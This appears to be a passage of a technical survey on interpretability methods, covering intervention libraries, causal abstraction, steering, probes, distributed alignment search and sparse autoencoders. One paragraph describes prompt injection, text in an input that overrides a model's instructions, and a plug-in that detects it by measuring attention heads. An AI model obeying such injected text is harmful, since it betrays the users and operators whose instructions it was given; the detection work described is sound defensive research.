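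A fixed set of types makes an experiment easier to read than a general program. Wu and colleagues' reproduction of causal tracing, for example, has one entry that adds noise to the name of a landmark and further entries that restore intact activations. The first entry would show whether the experiment used noise or a different landmark, a choice that mattered in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. The advantage is only partial, because researchers can define new types in their own code. One such type multiplies an activation by 0.3, but a reader who sees only its name in a configuration needs the code to know that.

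Speed gives little reason to prefer one library over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in four libraries (NNsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit), and it took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds in each. Pyvene can run on top of NNsight.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) brings similar tools to models that are already serving users. It presents a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program that runs language models efficiently but normally gives little access to their activations. The plug-in has two modes. Passive programming saves chosen activations and leaves the model's output unchanged, while active programming alters activations as the model generates text. In an intervention graph, a passive experiment has no setters. Seven of the eight use cases the paper lists are passive, and the eighth is steering.

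One passive use case looks for prompt injection, an attack that uses text in the input to override the model's instructions. The example configuration lists 41 attention heads in one of IBM's Granite models. The plug-in measures how strongly these heads attend to the original instructions, and a low score suggests an attack. The configuration gives no reason to trust these heads over others. Someone has to identify them beforehand, in what Ko and colleagues call the "build" step, which they place outside the project's scope.

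### Coverage without predictions

NNsight does extremely well on coverage. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it can express any experiment that a researcher could write with ordinary PyTorch hooks. Its economy is more doubtful. Getters and setters are simple, but C′ can contain any program, just as f in Patchscopes can be any function. A patch with a carefully chosen source input and a patch with random numbers are equally valid graphs. NNsight rules out cycles but very little else, so we learn almost nothing about a method from knowing that it fits.

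The model's half of the graph supports a few predictions. In the toy network no path leads from h4 to y, so patching or ablating h4 cannot change y, and the gradient of y with respect to h4 is zero. A probe at h4 could still recover h1, because a path leads from h1 to h4. Similarly, when a transformer predicts the token after a prompt, the final layer's outputs at earlier tokens have no path to that prediction, so editing them cannot change it, whatever a probe finds there. Most activations do have a path to the output, but a path shows only that an effect is possible, and two methods can still give different estimates of its size.

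In practice, different methods still have separate tools. *Interpreto* (2025) divides existing libraries into one family for attribution and another for mechanistic and concept-based methods. Captum, a broad attribution library for PyTorch, does not include unsupervised concept discovery. This division probably exists largely because users want different things, since NNsight's examples combine gradients and interventions in one program.

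Putting two methods in one library makes it easy to see where their results differ. Wu and colleagues used pyvene to look for gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B, with sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe identified the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token position. They also trained an intervention to find a single direction along which exchanging activations between two runs also exchanges "he" and "she". This worked at far fewer layers and positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a probe can do well on activations that play no causal role in the task. Pyvene collected and exchanged the activations, but the conclusion also depends on a claim about what the exchanged direction represents, which Wu and colleagues supplied when they chose the sentences and decided which pronoun should follow each exchange.

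## How does causal abstraction describe patching, ablation and steering?

An intervention graph specifies what a researcher changes in a network. Causal abstraction adds a prediction of what the result should be if an explanation of the network is right. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm, makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the two still agree. Geiger (2023) said in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* that more or less everything in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, fits within this framework. *Causal Abstraction* makes the full case and defines patching, ablation and steering in the same terms.

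### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. In the toy network, the rule for h4 is to copy h1, and the rule for y is 3·h1 + 2·h1·h2 + min(h3, 1). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that computer programs are causal models too, and points out that programmers already reason about cause and effect among variables when they debug.

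An intervention changes one or more of the rules. *Causal Abstraction* distinguishes three kinds:

- A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value, such as h1 = 0.
- A soft intervention replaces a variable's rule with another rule. For example, h4 could copy h2 instead of h1.
- An interventional turns the old rule into a new one, such as "whatever the old rule gives, plus 2".

Each kind of intervention includes the one before it. Fixing a value means installing a constant rule, and installing a new rule is a transformation that ignores the old one. Patching a whole site is a hard intervention because the value comes from the source run and does not depend on the base run. Zero ablation is also hard because the value is always zero. Steering needs an interventional because it adds a vector to whatever the network would have computed.

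### Testing an algorithm against a network

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two before adding the third. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write this hypothesis as an algorithm:

s = x + y

w = z

output = s + w

The hypothesis must also include a location for s, so suppose it is a site called L1. Ordinary runs can't test the hypothesis, because any correct method of adding gives the same answers. The researcher therefore patches both the algorithm and the network, using (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input.

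In the algorithm, s is 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the source input (4, 5, 6). Writing 9 into the base run gives a predicted output of 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher patches L1 from the source run into the base run. If L1 holds the partial sum and the network uses it as the algorithm does, the output will be 12. An output of 6 would mean that the patch had no effect.

The equality has to hold for every pair of inputs, because one success is weak evidence. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the digits 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The researcher also has to run the corresponding test for w at a second site.

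The choice of pairs matters when it isn't possible to try them all. The pair above is a poor one, because each number in the source input is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base input. An output of 12 therefore shows that the site supplies two of the numbers, but not which two. Changing the source input to (4, 6, 9) separates all the possibilities:

| What the site supplies to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
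|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The same problem arises with real models. Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a transformer adding 17 and 25. The units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1. Patching in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests for such a carry variable but warns that an apparent carry is probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two were perfectly correlated in the input pairs used. Geiger's pair would tell them apart, since patching in the tens digit of 77 would give 72 instead of 32.

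Passing the test on a complete set of pairs shows that L1 determines the partial sum and that the output depends on L1 only through that sum. It doesn't show that the network has already added x and y by L1. L1 might hold them separately, and the network might add them later. Replacing both numbers has the same effect on the output as replacing their sum, so such a network would also pass.

### The square that must commute

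The general version of this test, exact transformation, uses two maps. The alignment map, τ, translates the network's variables into the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For any network intervention i, there are then two routes to a result:

- Apply i to the network, run it, and translate the outcome with τ.
- Translate i with ω, apply the translated intervention to the algorithm, and run that.

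The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if both routes always end in the same place:

τ(run(network with i)) = run(algorithm with ω(i))

i, ω(i) and the two outcomes form the corners of a square that commutes, meaning that both routes through it give the same result. In the example, i writes the source activation into L1, ω(i) sets s to 9, and both routes give an output of 12. The requirement also covers ordinary runs, because supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables.

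Exact transformation puts few limits on τ, which could mix activations from across the network into every variable of the algorithm. Constructive abstraction is stricter. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of network variables and puts the rest in a group that the algorithm ignores. For the toy network, h4 could go in the ignored group.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that illustrates the grouping. Two of its hidden values are max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). They are equal only when x1 = x2, so the alignment map turns these two continuous values into a single true-or-false variable meaning "x1 equals x2". Information about how far apart x1 and x2 were is lost in the algorithm.

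*Causal Abstraction* gives a procedure for translating hidden activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers run the network and the algorithm on the same input, then match the activation at the site with the value of the corresponding variable. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values in the algorithm, the hypothesis has already failed. An activation that no input produces has no translation, so the test covers only activations that occur in real runs.

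If a task is small enough, researchers can test every combination of base and source inputs. One example task is to compare two pairs of shapes and report whether both pairs match or both differ. Each of the four shapes can be one of three kinds, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. A network passed all these tests, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues had chosen its weights by hand to make it pass.

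### Partial agreement

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patched runs with the predicted output ÷ all patched runs

IIA compares only the final outputs. If every source input were the same as its base input, the patches would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. IIA belongs to a family of scores in which the researcher chooses how to measure agreement, which interventions to try, and how to summarize the results. For instance, reporting the worst case instead of the average would give a low score to an algorithm that is right on all but a few inputs.

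Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to models that judge how two sentences are logically related. A BERT-based transformer reached 88% accuracy on the task and partly matched the structure of a logical algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached only 46% and did not match it. This shows that a network can fail the test, although one that made so many errors was unlikely to match a correct algorithm.

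Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on a version of GPT-2 small that had learned to add three numbers perfectly. At each of its 12 layers, they tested seven hypotheses, one for each number, one for each pair and one for the full sum. They searched for the part of the residual stream that best fitted each hypothesis instead of patching whole activations.

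Each number could be located separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum could be located at layer 11. Between those layers, most of the hypotheses were partly right. Among the pairs, x + y scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y. The results don't support a simple account in which the network adds two numbers at one layer and the third at a later one.

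The full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the network had not yet done any addition. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it is only the claim that the inputs determine the output. A high IIA therefore means little unless the proposed algorithm could have been wrong.

Middling scores are also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an IIA of 70% might mean that an algorithm is mostly right or that it is completely misleading. They assign different inputs to different algorithms and leave the remainder to the trivial one. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs with perfect IIA, but one combination explained 75%. Since the procedure chooses inputs on which the algorithms do well, the informative result is how many inputs qualify, rather than the perfect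 score.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the inputs into a region where an explanation works and a region where it fails, then looks for what distinguishes the two. This gives a researcher more information than a single average does.

All these tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) note that people can do this for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the network's structure, researchers can instead learn an algorithm's variables from measurements.

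### Which interventions behave like separate settings?

If two hard interventions target different variables, their order doesn't matter. Setting h1 to 0 and then h2 to 5 gives the same model as setting h2 first. If they target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one, so setting h1 to 0 and then to 5 is the same as just setting it to 5. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that any finite sequence of hard interventions is therefore equal to a single one, which keeps the last value assigned to each variable.

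*Causal Abstraction* calls a set of interventions an intervention algebra if it has the same structure under composition as hard interventions on some set of variables. Exact transformation requires such an algebra for both the network and the algorithm. This requirement makes precise the idea that a network has separate parts, because a researcher can change one without disturbing a change to another.

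Those parts needn't be the network's original variables. For example, an intervention can set a single digit of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 4,217 to 5 and the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,057 in either order, and a later change to the tens digit replaces the earlier one. Each digit acts as its own variable, even though the model stores one number. This makes it possible to patch one direction within an activation vector after a change of coordinates.

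Soft interventions on single variables always generate an intervention algebra, but interventionals may not. For example, suppose a variable has the rule "true if X is greater than 5". A soft intervention could replace this with "true if X is at most 5", while an interventional could reverse whatever the current rule gives. Both produce the same model the first time. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original rule. Saulus and colleagues write that such interventions "require more care".

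The following two consequences are derivations from the definitions and do not appear in *Causal Abstraction*.

**Adding a steering vector.** If the old rule gives an activation a, adding the vector v once gives a + v, and adding it twice gives a + 2v. Under the later-write-wins property, repeating an intervention should change nothing, so additive steering breaks this property unless v is zero. Two different vectors added at the same site also accumulate, instead of the later one replacing the earlier one. A steering strength of 5 therefore specifies a shift from the site's existing activation, not a value for the site.

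There are two ways to restore the property. A researcher can set the activation's component along a direction to a fixed value instead of adding to it. If u is a vector of length 1 and c is the chosen value, the new activation is

a + (c − u·a)u

Once the component along u is set to c, repeating the operation changes nothing. Alternatively, for a particular network, a researcher can describe steering as a soft intervention that installs the fixed rule "the original rule plus v". Installing this rule twice is the same as installing it once, so steering then fits the formal definition, but the description no longer matches code that adds the vector twice.

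**Erasing two directions.** To erase a direction u from an activation, a researcher subtracts the component along it, leaving a − (u·a)u. Doing this twice is the same as doing it once. But suppose the researcher erases u and then another direction w, also of length 1. The result is

a − (u·a)u − (w·a)w + (u·w)(u·a)w

Erasing w before u gives

a − (u·a)u − (w·a)w + (u·w)(w·a)u

Only the last terms differ, and the difference between them is

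(u·w)[(u·a)w − (w·a)u]

This is zero for every activation only if u and w are at right angles (u·w = 0) or point in the same or opposite directions.

With a = (1, 1), u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), erasing u and then w gives (−0.48, 0.36), while erasing w and then u gives (0, −0.12). In the first case, erasing w reintroduces a component of −0.48 along u, so u is no longer erased. Directions fitted separately for two concepts need not be orthogonal. The safe procedure is to erase the plane containing both directions, which treats the two concepts as one variable.

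### Mediation and path patching

Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on an output passes through a chosen site, the mediator. Its causal model is a chain from input to mediator to output, with a possible extra arrow directly from input to output. For the adding network, suppose L1 does hold x + y and the input changes from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6). There are three effects to calculate:

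- The total effect compares two ordinary runs: 15 − 6 = 9.
- The indirect effect keeps the base input but gives L1 its value from the source run: 12 − 6 = 6.
- The direct effect uses the source input but holds L1 at its base value. The output is 3 + 6 = 9, so the effect is 9 − 6 = 3.

The indirect effect is the patched output minus the original output. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite direction, which would give −6 here. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) patches an attention head's activation from the intact sequence into a run on a corrupted one, and measures how much the probability of the target token rises. Two papers can therefore report "indirect effects" that differ in sign, or in which run they patch, even if their findings about the model agree.

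Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but only because the network computes a sum. If it computed (x + y)·z instead, the output would be 9 for the base input and 54 for the source input, a total effect of 45. The indirect effect would be 9·3 − 9 = 18 and the direct effect 3·6 − 9 = 9, which sum to only 27. The remaining 18 arises only when both factors change, so neither effect includes it. The percentage of an effect "explained" by a site is therefore unreliable when the site interacts with other parts of the network.

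If the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, the site is a complete mediator. *Causal Abstraction* shows that this is equivalent to having a causal model with no direct arrow from input to output. L1 is not a complete mediator, because z also reaches the output without passing through L1. The entire residual stream between two layers, across all token positions, is always a complete mediator, because later layers receive all their input through it. Complete mediation shows where information passes, and the abstraction test can also predict the exact output of each patch.

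Path patching, which an intervention graph carries out by sending a new value to only one operation, becomes a recursive patch in causal abstraction. One patched run supplies the value for another:

1. Run the base input with the sending component patched from the source run. Hold any components on other routes at their base values, and save the value at the receiving component.
2. Run the base input again with only the receiving component set to the saved value, and read the output.

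In the toy network, let the sender be h1 and the receiver be the term 2·h1·h2. If h1 is 0 in the source run, the first step gives 0 for this term. Writing only that 0 into the base run gives y = 4, the same result as changing a single edge in the intervention graph. The two formalisms describe the same experiment, but the recursive version makes clear that the written value is the one the receiver would have had if only the sender's message had changed.

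### Ablation as a switch

*Causal Abstraction* describes ablation using only an input, an output and a switch. The switch is normally 0, and the output is then whatever the network normally gives. Ablating the site sets the switch to 1, and the output then follows a hypothesis about what the ablation will do.

For example, researchers might try to erase the concept "dog" from a model that writes captions. They predict that captions for pictures of dogs will become inaccurate and all others will stay the same. The causal model is an exact transformation of the network only if both predictions are true. If the ablation also makes captions for cats inaccurate, the test fails, even though the captions for dogs got worse as predicted.

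Circuit analysis uses the same switch to test a different hypothesis. A circuit is a set of connections thought to be sufficient for some behaviour. Setting the switch to 1 cuts all the other connections, and the hypothesis is that the model will still show the behaviour. Its output on unrelated inputs doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing, which also resamples values inside the circuit, fits the same three-variable model.

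This translation covers many methods, but the resulting causal models explain little. When the switch is 0, the "algorithm" is just the network's input–output behaviour, with no intermediate steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no variable for the concept or its possible values. Ablation can therefore show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

In the adding network, suppose that zeroing L1 makes the network output z alone. This shows that L1 matters and that the missing part is x + y. But zeroing tests only one value of L1, so it doesn't show whether a partial sum of 9 would raise the output by 6 compared with a partial sum of 3, as the algorithm predicts. A patch tests this directly, and patches from many source inputs test it across the whole range of sums.

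### Steering and control

Patches and steering vectors differ in where their values come from. In his 2023 talk, Geiger stressed that a patch sets a site to a value it has for some input. Steering may produce an activation that no input would.

The guarantee for patches applies to each site separately, so a patched run can still combine values that never occur together in normal runs. In the toy network, h4 always equals h1 in normal runs. Patching h1 to 0 while h4 remains 1 breaks that pattern, even though each value is normal on its own. This is harmless here because the output doesn't depend on h4, but a network that compared h1 and h4 might behave strangely.

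Steering can move a network much further from normal operation. Suppose we add a value h5 to the toy network that is 0 on every input, and add 10·h5 to the formula for y. Steering h5 up by 1 raises y from 6 to 16, so h5 looks extremely important. Patching h5 never has any effect, because it can only replace 0 with 0. *Causal Abstraction* describes this possibility in general terms. Patching must have no effect at any site whose activation is the same on every input, so the two methods will disagree at such a site whenever the network responds to steering there.

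The framework can still represent steering if ω is defined on steering interventions instead of patches. The network intervention "add this vector" might then correspond to "make the answer polite" in the causal model, and the square would commute if the answers did become polite. This would show that the vector controls politeness, but not that the network uses that direction when it produces a polite answer on its own. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that an analysis without patches can reveal how to control a network's reasoning but will fail to uncover how the network reasons.

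*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two by comparing the steering vector with the activation that the model computes for the target behaviour. If steering has recreated that activation, this is some evidence that the model continues from it as it normally would. A changed answer alone is weaker evidence, because different steering vectors can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour does not identify a unique internal representation.

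## Where do probes and dictionary learning fit in a causal framework?

A patch replaces everything at a site, but a network may spread one concept over several numbers in an activation and use each of those numbers for several concepts. *Causal Abstraction* defines features as values that a researcher can change one at a time, like the digits of a whole number. Learning features means choosing new coordinates for the activation that make this possible. Probes and dictionary learning are different ways of choosing those coordinates.

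### Two bits in tilted coordinates

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the idea with a network that receives two bits, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, it stores two real numbers, which are the bits after a 20-degree rotation:

y1 = cos(20°)·x1 + sin(20°)·x2

y2 = −sin(20°)·x1 + cos(20°)·x2

| x1, x2 | y1 | y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
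| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

To compute the output, the network undoes the rotation and checks whether the two recovered bits add up to 2.

Suppose a researcher wants to change only the second bit of the base input (1, 0), using (0, 1) as the source input. Patching y2 gives the pair (0.94, 0.94), from which the network recovers values of 0.56 and 1.20 for the two bits. These add up to 1.77, so the output stays at 0 when it should have become 1. The correct pair for (1, 1) is (1.28, 0.60). Both numbers differ from those in the base run, so patching y1 or y2 alone can't produce it.

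The patch works if the researcher undoes the tilt first. Rotating both activations back gives (1, 0) for the base run and (0, 1) for the source run. Copying the source run's second coordinate into the base run gives (1, 1), and restoring the tilt gives (1.28, 0.60), so the network outputs 1. *Causal Abstraction* calls this operation a distributed interchange intervention.

### Coordinates that lose nothing

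The rotation is an example of a bijective translation. This is a map, τ, that matches every complete setting of a network's variables with exactly one setting of the new variables, and the reverse, so no information is lost in either direction. The network's rule in the new coordinates is to translate back, apply the old rule, and translate forward again:

new rule(v) = τ(old rule(τ⁻¹(v)))

Fixing one of the new coordinates corresponds to an interventional on the original network. This interventional runs the old rule, translates the result into the new coordinates, overwrites one of them and translates back. Such interventionals always form an intervention algebra, which means that they behave like settings of separate variables.

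The new coordinate directions needn't be at right angles. Erasing the directions u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (1, 1) gave different results in different orders, because each erasure ignored the other direction. With u and w as coordinates, the activation is 0.25u + 1.25w, and setting the two amounts to zero gives (0, 0) in either order. But a direction by itself doesn't determine what it means to change a feature and hold everything else fixed, because that also depends on the other coordinate directions. Setting the amount of u to zero leaves 1.25w, or (0.75, 1). If the second direction had been (0, 1) instead of w, the same edit would have left (0, 1).

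*Causal Abstraction* proves that every bijective translation is an exact transformation, so the square in the previous section always commutes. For example, rotating the two-bit network back by 37 degrees describes it as exactly as rotating it back by 20. The 37-degree coordinates fail only when a researcher compares them with the algorithm "output 1 if both bits are 1", because neither coordinate is a bit. Only the comparison with an algorithm therefore provides evidence for a choice of coordinates.

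### Four ways to choose

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes as its new coordinates the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. According to *Causal Abstraction*, researchers have used PCA to look for gender, sentiment and truthfulness. PCA needs no labels, but it doesn't account for how the network uses the activations. In the toy network, suppose h1 varies between 0 and 1 while h3 varies between 2 and 100. Nearly all the variation in (h1, h3) is then along h3, so h3 dominates the first principal component. Yet changing h3 within that range never affects y, because h3 is always above its ceiling of 1.

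A linear probe reads a concept from an activation, and its weights also define coordinates. If a probe has k independent rows of weights, the rows span a block of k dimensions, and the directions at right angles to all of them span the rest of the space. To express the probe in a causal framework, a researcher rotates the activation so that the first k coordinates cover the probe's block, then matches the concept with that block and patches it like any other variable. Matching the concept with the block is a causal hypothesis, which may be false even if the concept is readable there.

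The toy network shows how little labels can narrow the choice. If we treat h1 and h4 as one site with two numbers and train a probe to predict h1 from it, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts perfectly, because h4 copies h1. The table shows the result of patching each probe's coordinate from a source run with h1 = 0 into the usual base run, where y = 6. An algorithm that uses h1 correctly predicts y = 1.

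| Probe's weights on h1 and h4 | y after the patch |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0 and 1 | 6 |

All four probes have perfect accuracy. The last has found the idle copy, and the third overshoots because it pushes h1 below zero.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the effect of the patches themselves to choose the coordinates. The researcher supplies an algorithm and decides how many dimensions each of its variables should get. DAS then fits a rotation matrix, Q, while the network's own weights stay fixed. With m as a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to exchange, the patched activation is

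a_new = Q[m·(Qᵀa_source) + (1 − m)·(Qᵀa_base)]

where the products with m apply to each coordinate separately. Multiplying by Qᵀ moves into the new coordinates, and multiplying by Q moves back. For every base input b and source input s, the researcher runs the patched network and the equally patched algorithm. The loss is

loss(Q) = Σ −log P(algorithm's patched answer | network patched with Q)

summed over the pairs (b, s). It is small when the network gives high probability to whatever the algorithm predicts. With several variables, each pair becomes a base input and several source inputs. The search for a gender direction in Pythia-6.9B used this kind of training.

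In the earlier task of comparing pairs of shapes, the network that passed every test had hand-chosen weights. DAS can test a trained network on the same task, where looking at the weights provides no insight. *Causal Abstraction* reports that DAS found a rotation after which the same algorithm was an abstraction of the network, so the concepts were present in the network but not aligned with its original coordinates.

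DAS rules out most of the bad probes in the toy example, but it doesn't find a unique answer. A unit direction with components (u1, u2) gives the right output for every pair of runs only if u1(u1 + u2) = 1. Apart from a change of sign, the two solutions are h1 alone and an equal mix of h1 and the useless h4. Both score perfectly because h1 and h4 never differ in normal runs.

Differential binary masking fits the mask m instead of Q. It takes existing coordinates, such as neurons or principal components, and looks for the subset whose exchange between runs has the predicted effect. A simpler alternative is to train a probe on the features with a penalty that forces it to rely on only a few of them. This selects features by correlation, so it would pick h4 as readily as h1.

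### More features than dimensions

*Causal Abstraction* also treats SAEs as coordinate changes. The paper argues that an SAE's encoder and decoder would form a bijective translation if the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, but in practice the reconstruction error is never zero, so the SAE is only an approximate transformation.

The number of features creates a further problem. An SAE with 16 times as many features as dimensions turns the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small activation into 12,288 feature strengths. Even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, decoding a list of feature strengths and encoding the result might give a different list.

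Suppose a dictionary has features 1, 2 and 3, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder always finds the exact description with the smallest total strength. It describes the activation (0.6, 0) as 0.6 of feature 1. A researcher then sets feature 2 to 0.8 and keeps feature 1 at 0.6, which produces the activation (0.6, 0.8). The encoder describes this activation as 1 unit of feature 3, because a total of 1 is smaller than 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. When the researcher reads the features again, feature 3 is on instead of features 1 and 2, even though the researcher never changed feature 3.

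Each feature can be set independently in the list of strengths but not in the network, which receives only two numbers. Many different lists produce the same two numbers. Features that are rarely active together interfere less often, which is one reason to want a sparse dictionary. Sparsity reduces the problem, but it doesn't restore the one-to-one match that the definition requires.

### The part that no feature explains

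An SAE splits an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error term e:

e = x − x̂

Experimenters have to decide what to do with e. If they write x̂ into the network in place of x, the output changes even before they alter a feature. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a language model predict text as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Inserting SAEs at several layers, to study connections between their features, can do more damage. Neel Nanda replied that converting the loss in prediction quality into compute is hard to do well, and that SAEs could be useful despite imperfect reconstruction. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE might miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, while the prediction error rises by only a fraction of a unit.

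The usual remedy is to save e and add it back after changing a feature. If d is the feature's direction, f is its original strength and c is the new one, then

x_new = x̂ + (c − f)d + e = x + (c − f)d

Setting c equal to f now leaves the run unchanged, so any effect must come from changing the feature. Like steering, the intervention adds a multiple of one vector, but here the multiple depends on the input. The encoder is needed only to supply f, and the SAE's other features drop out of the formula.

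Keeping the error also keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. Suppose x = (1, 0.5), and the SAE gives a feature with direction (1, 0) a strength of 0.8 and finds nothing else. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.5). Setting the feature to zero and adding the error back gives (0.2, 0.5), so a fifth of the activation along the feature's direction remains after the ablation. An SAE is likely to make this kind of mistake because the penalty on size during training rewards it for underestimating strengths. Leaving the error out would give (0, 0), but that also removes the 0.5 unrelated to the feature.

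Patches have the same problem. If a researcher copies a feature's strength from a source run but keeps the base run's error, any part of the concept that lies in the error isn't copied. A failed patch could then mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that the SAE captured only part of it. Treating the error as an extra feature makes the reconstruction exact, but it doesn't make the translation bijective, because it adds another 768 numbers to the 12,288 that already describe a 768-number activation.

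### Do SAEs find the same units?

Even a redundant and inexact dictionary could reveal the network's real parts if every good dictionary contained the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds by comparing SAEs of different sizes, looking for a complete set of features that don't break down into simpler ones.

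"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness by stitching, which moves features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some of these features replaced similar ones in the smaller SAE with little effect. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE had missed information and its dictionary was incomplete. Nothing in the method indicates how large a dictionary must be to be complete.

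"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features break down by training a second SAE on the first one's directions instead of on activations. The first SAE had 49,152 features, from GPT-2 small, and the second had 2,304. The second described each original direction with about four of its own and accounted for roughly 55% of the variation among them. It split a feature for Einstein, for example, into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". "Einstein" can therefore be one unit or several, depending on the dictionary size a researcher chooses, though the large SAE's features may be more than combinations, since 45% of the variation remained unexplained.

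In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect findings that SAEs, probes, attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to ask whether a question is identifiable (whether the evidence could single out one answer) and to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Interpretable features are weak evidence that a network computes with them if a similar method also finds interpretable features in a random network.

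### The return to neurons

When Anthropic (2023) introduced its work on dictionary learning, it argued against using the simplest coordinates, individual neurons, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates two possible causes. A network may store concepts in directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with its neurons, as in the two-bit example, in which case a rotation is enough to give each concept its own coordinate. Or it may store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. No rotation can separate the concepts this way when they outnumber the neurons, so only superposition calls for something like an SAE.

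*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find one of the best-known polysemantic neurons, which was in an image classifier and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. The last layer of the same classifier had almost no interpretable neurons. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of its neurons were easy to interpret.

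Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to neurons branching out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Different people could count this as one job or three, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and how "one thing" is defined.

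Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

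This finding conflicts less with the older view than it appears to. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, still describes neurons as polysemantic, because each contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. A neuron could do one thing at a time and still do different things on different inputs. A readable neuron also doesn't have to be a complete unit. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

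Neurons have an advantage over SAE features that doesn't depend on how tidy they are. A feed-forward block's output is an exact sum, in which each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector:

output = a1·w1 + a2·w2 + a3·w3 + …

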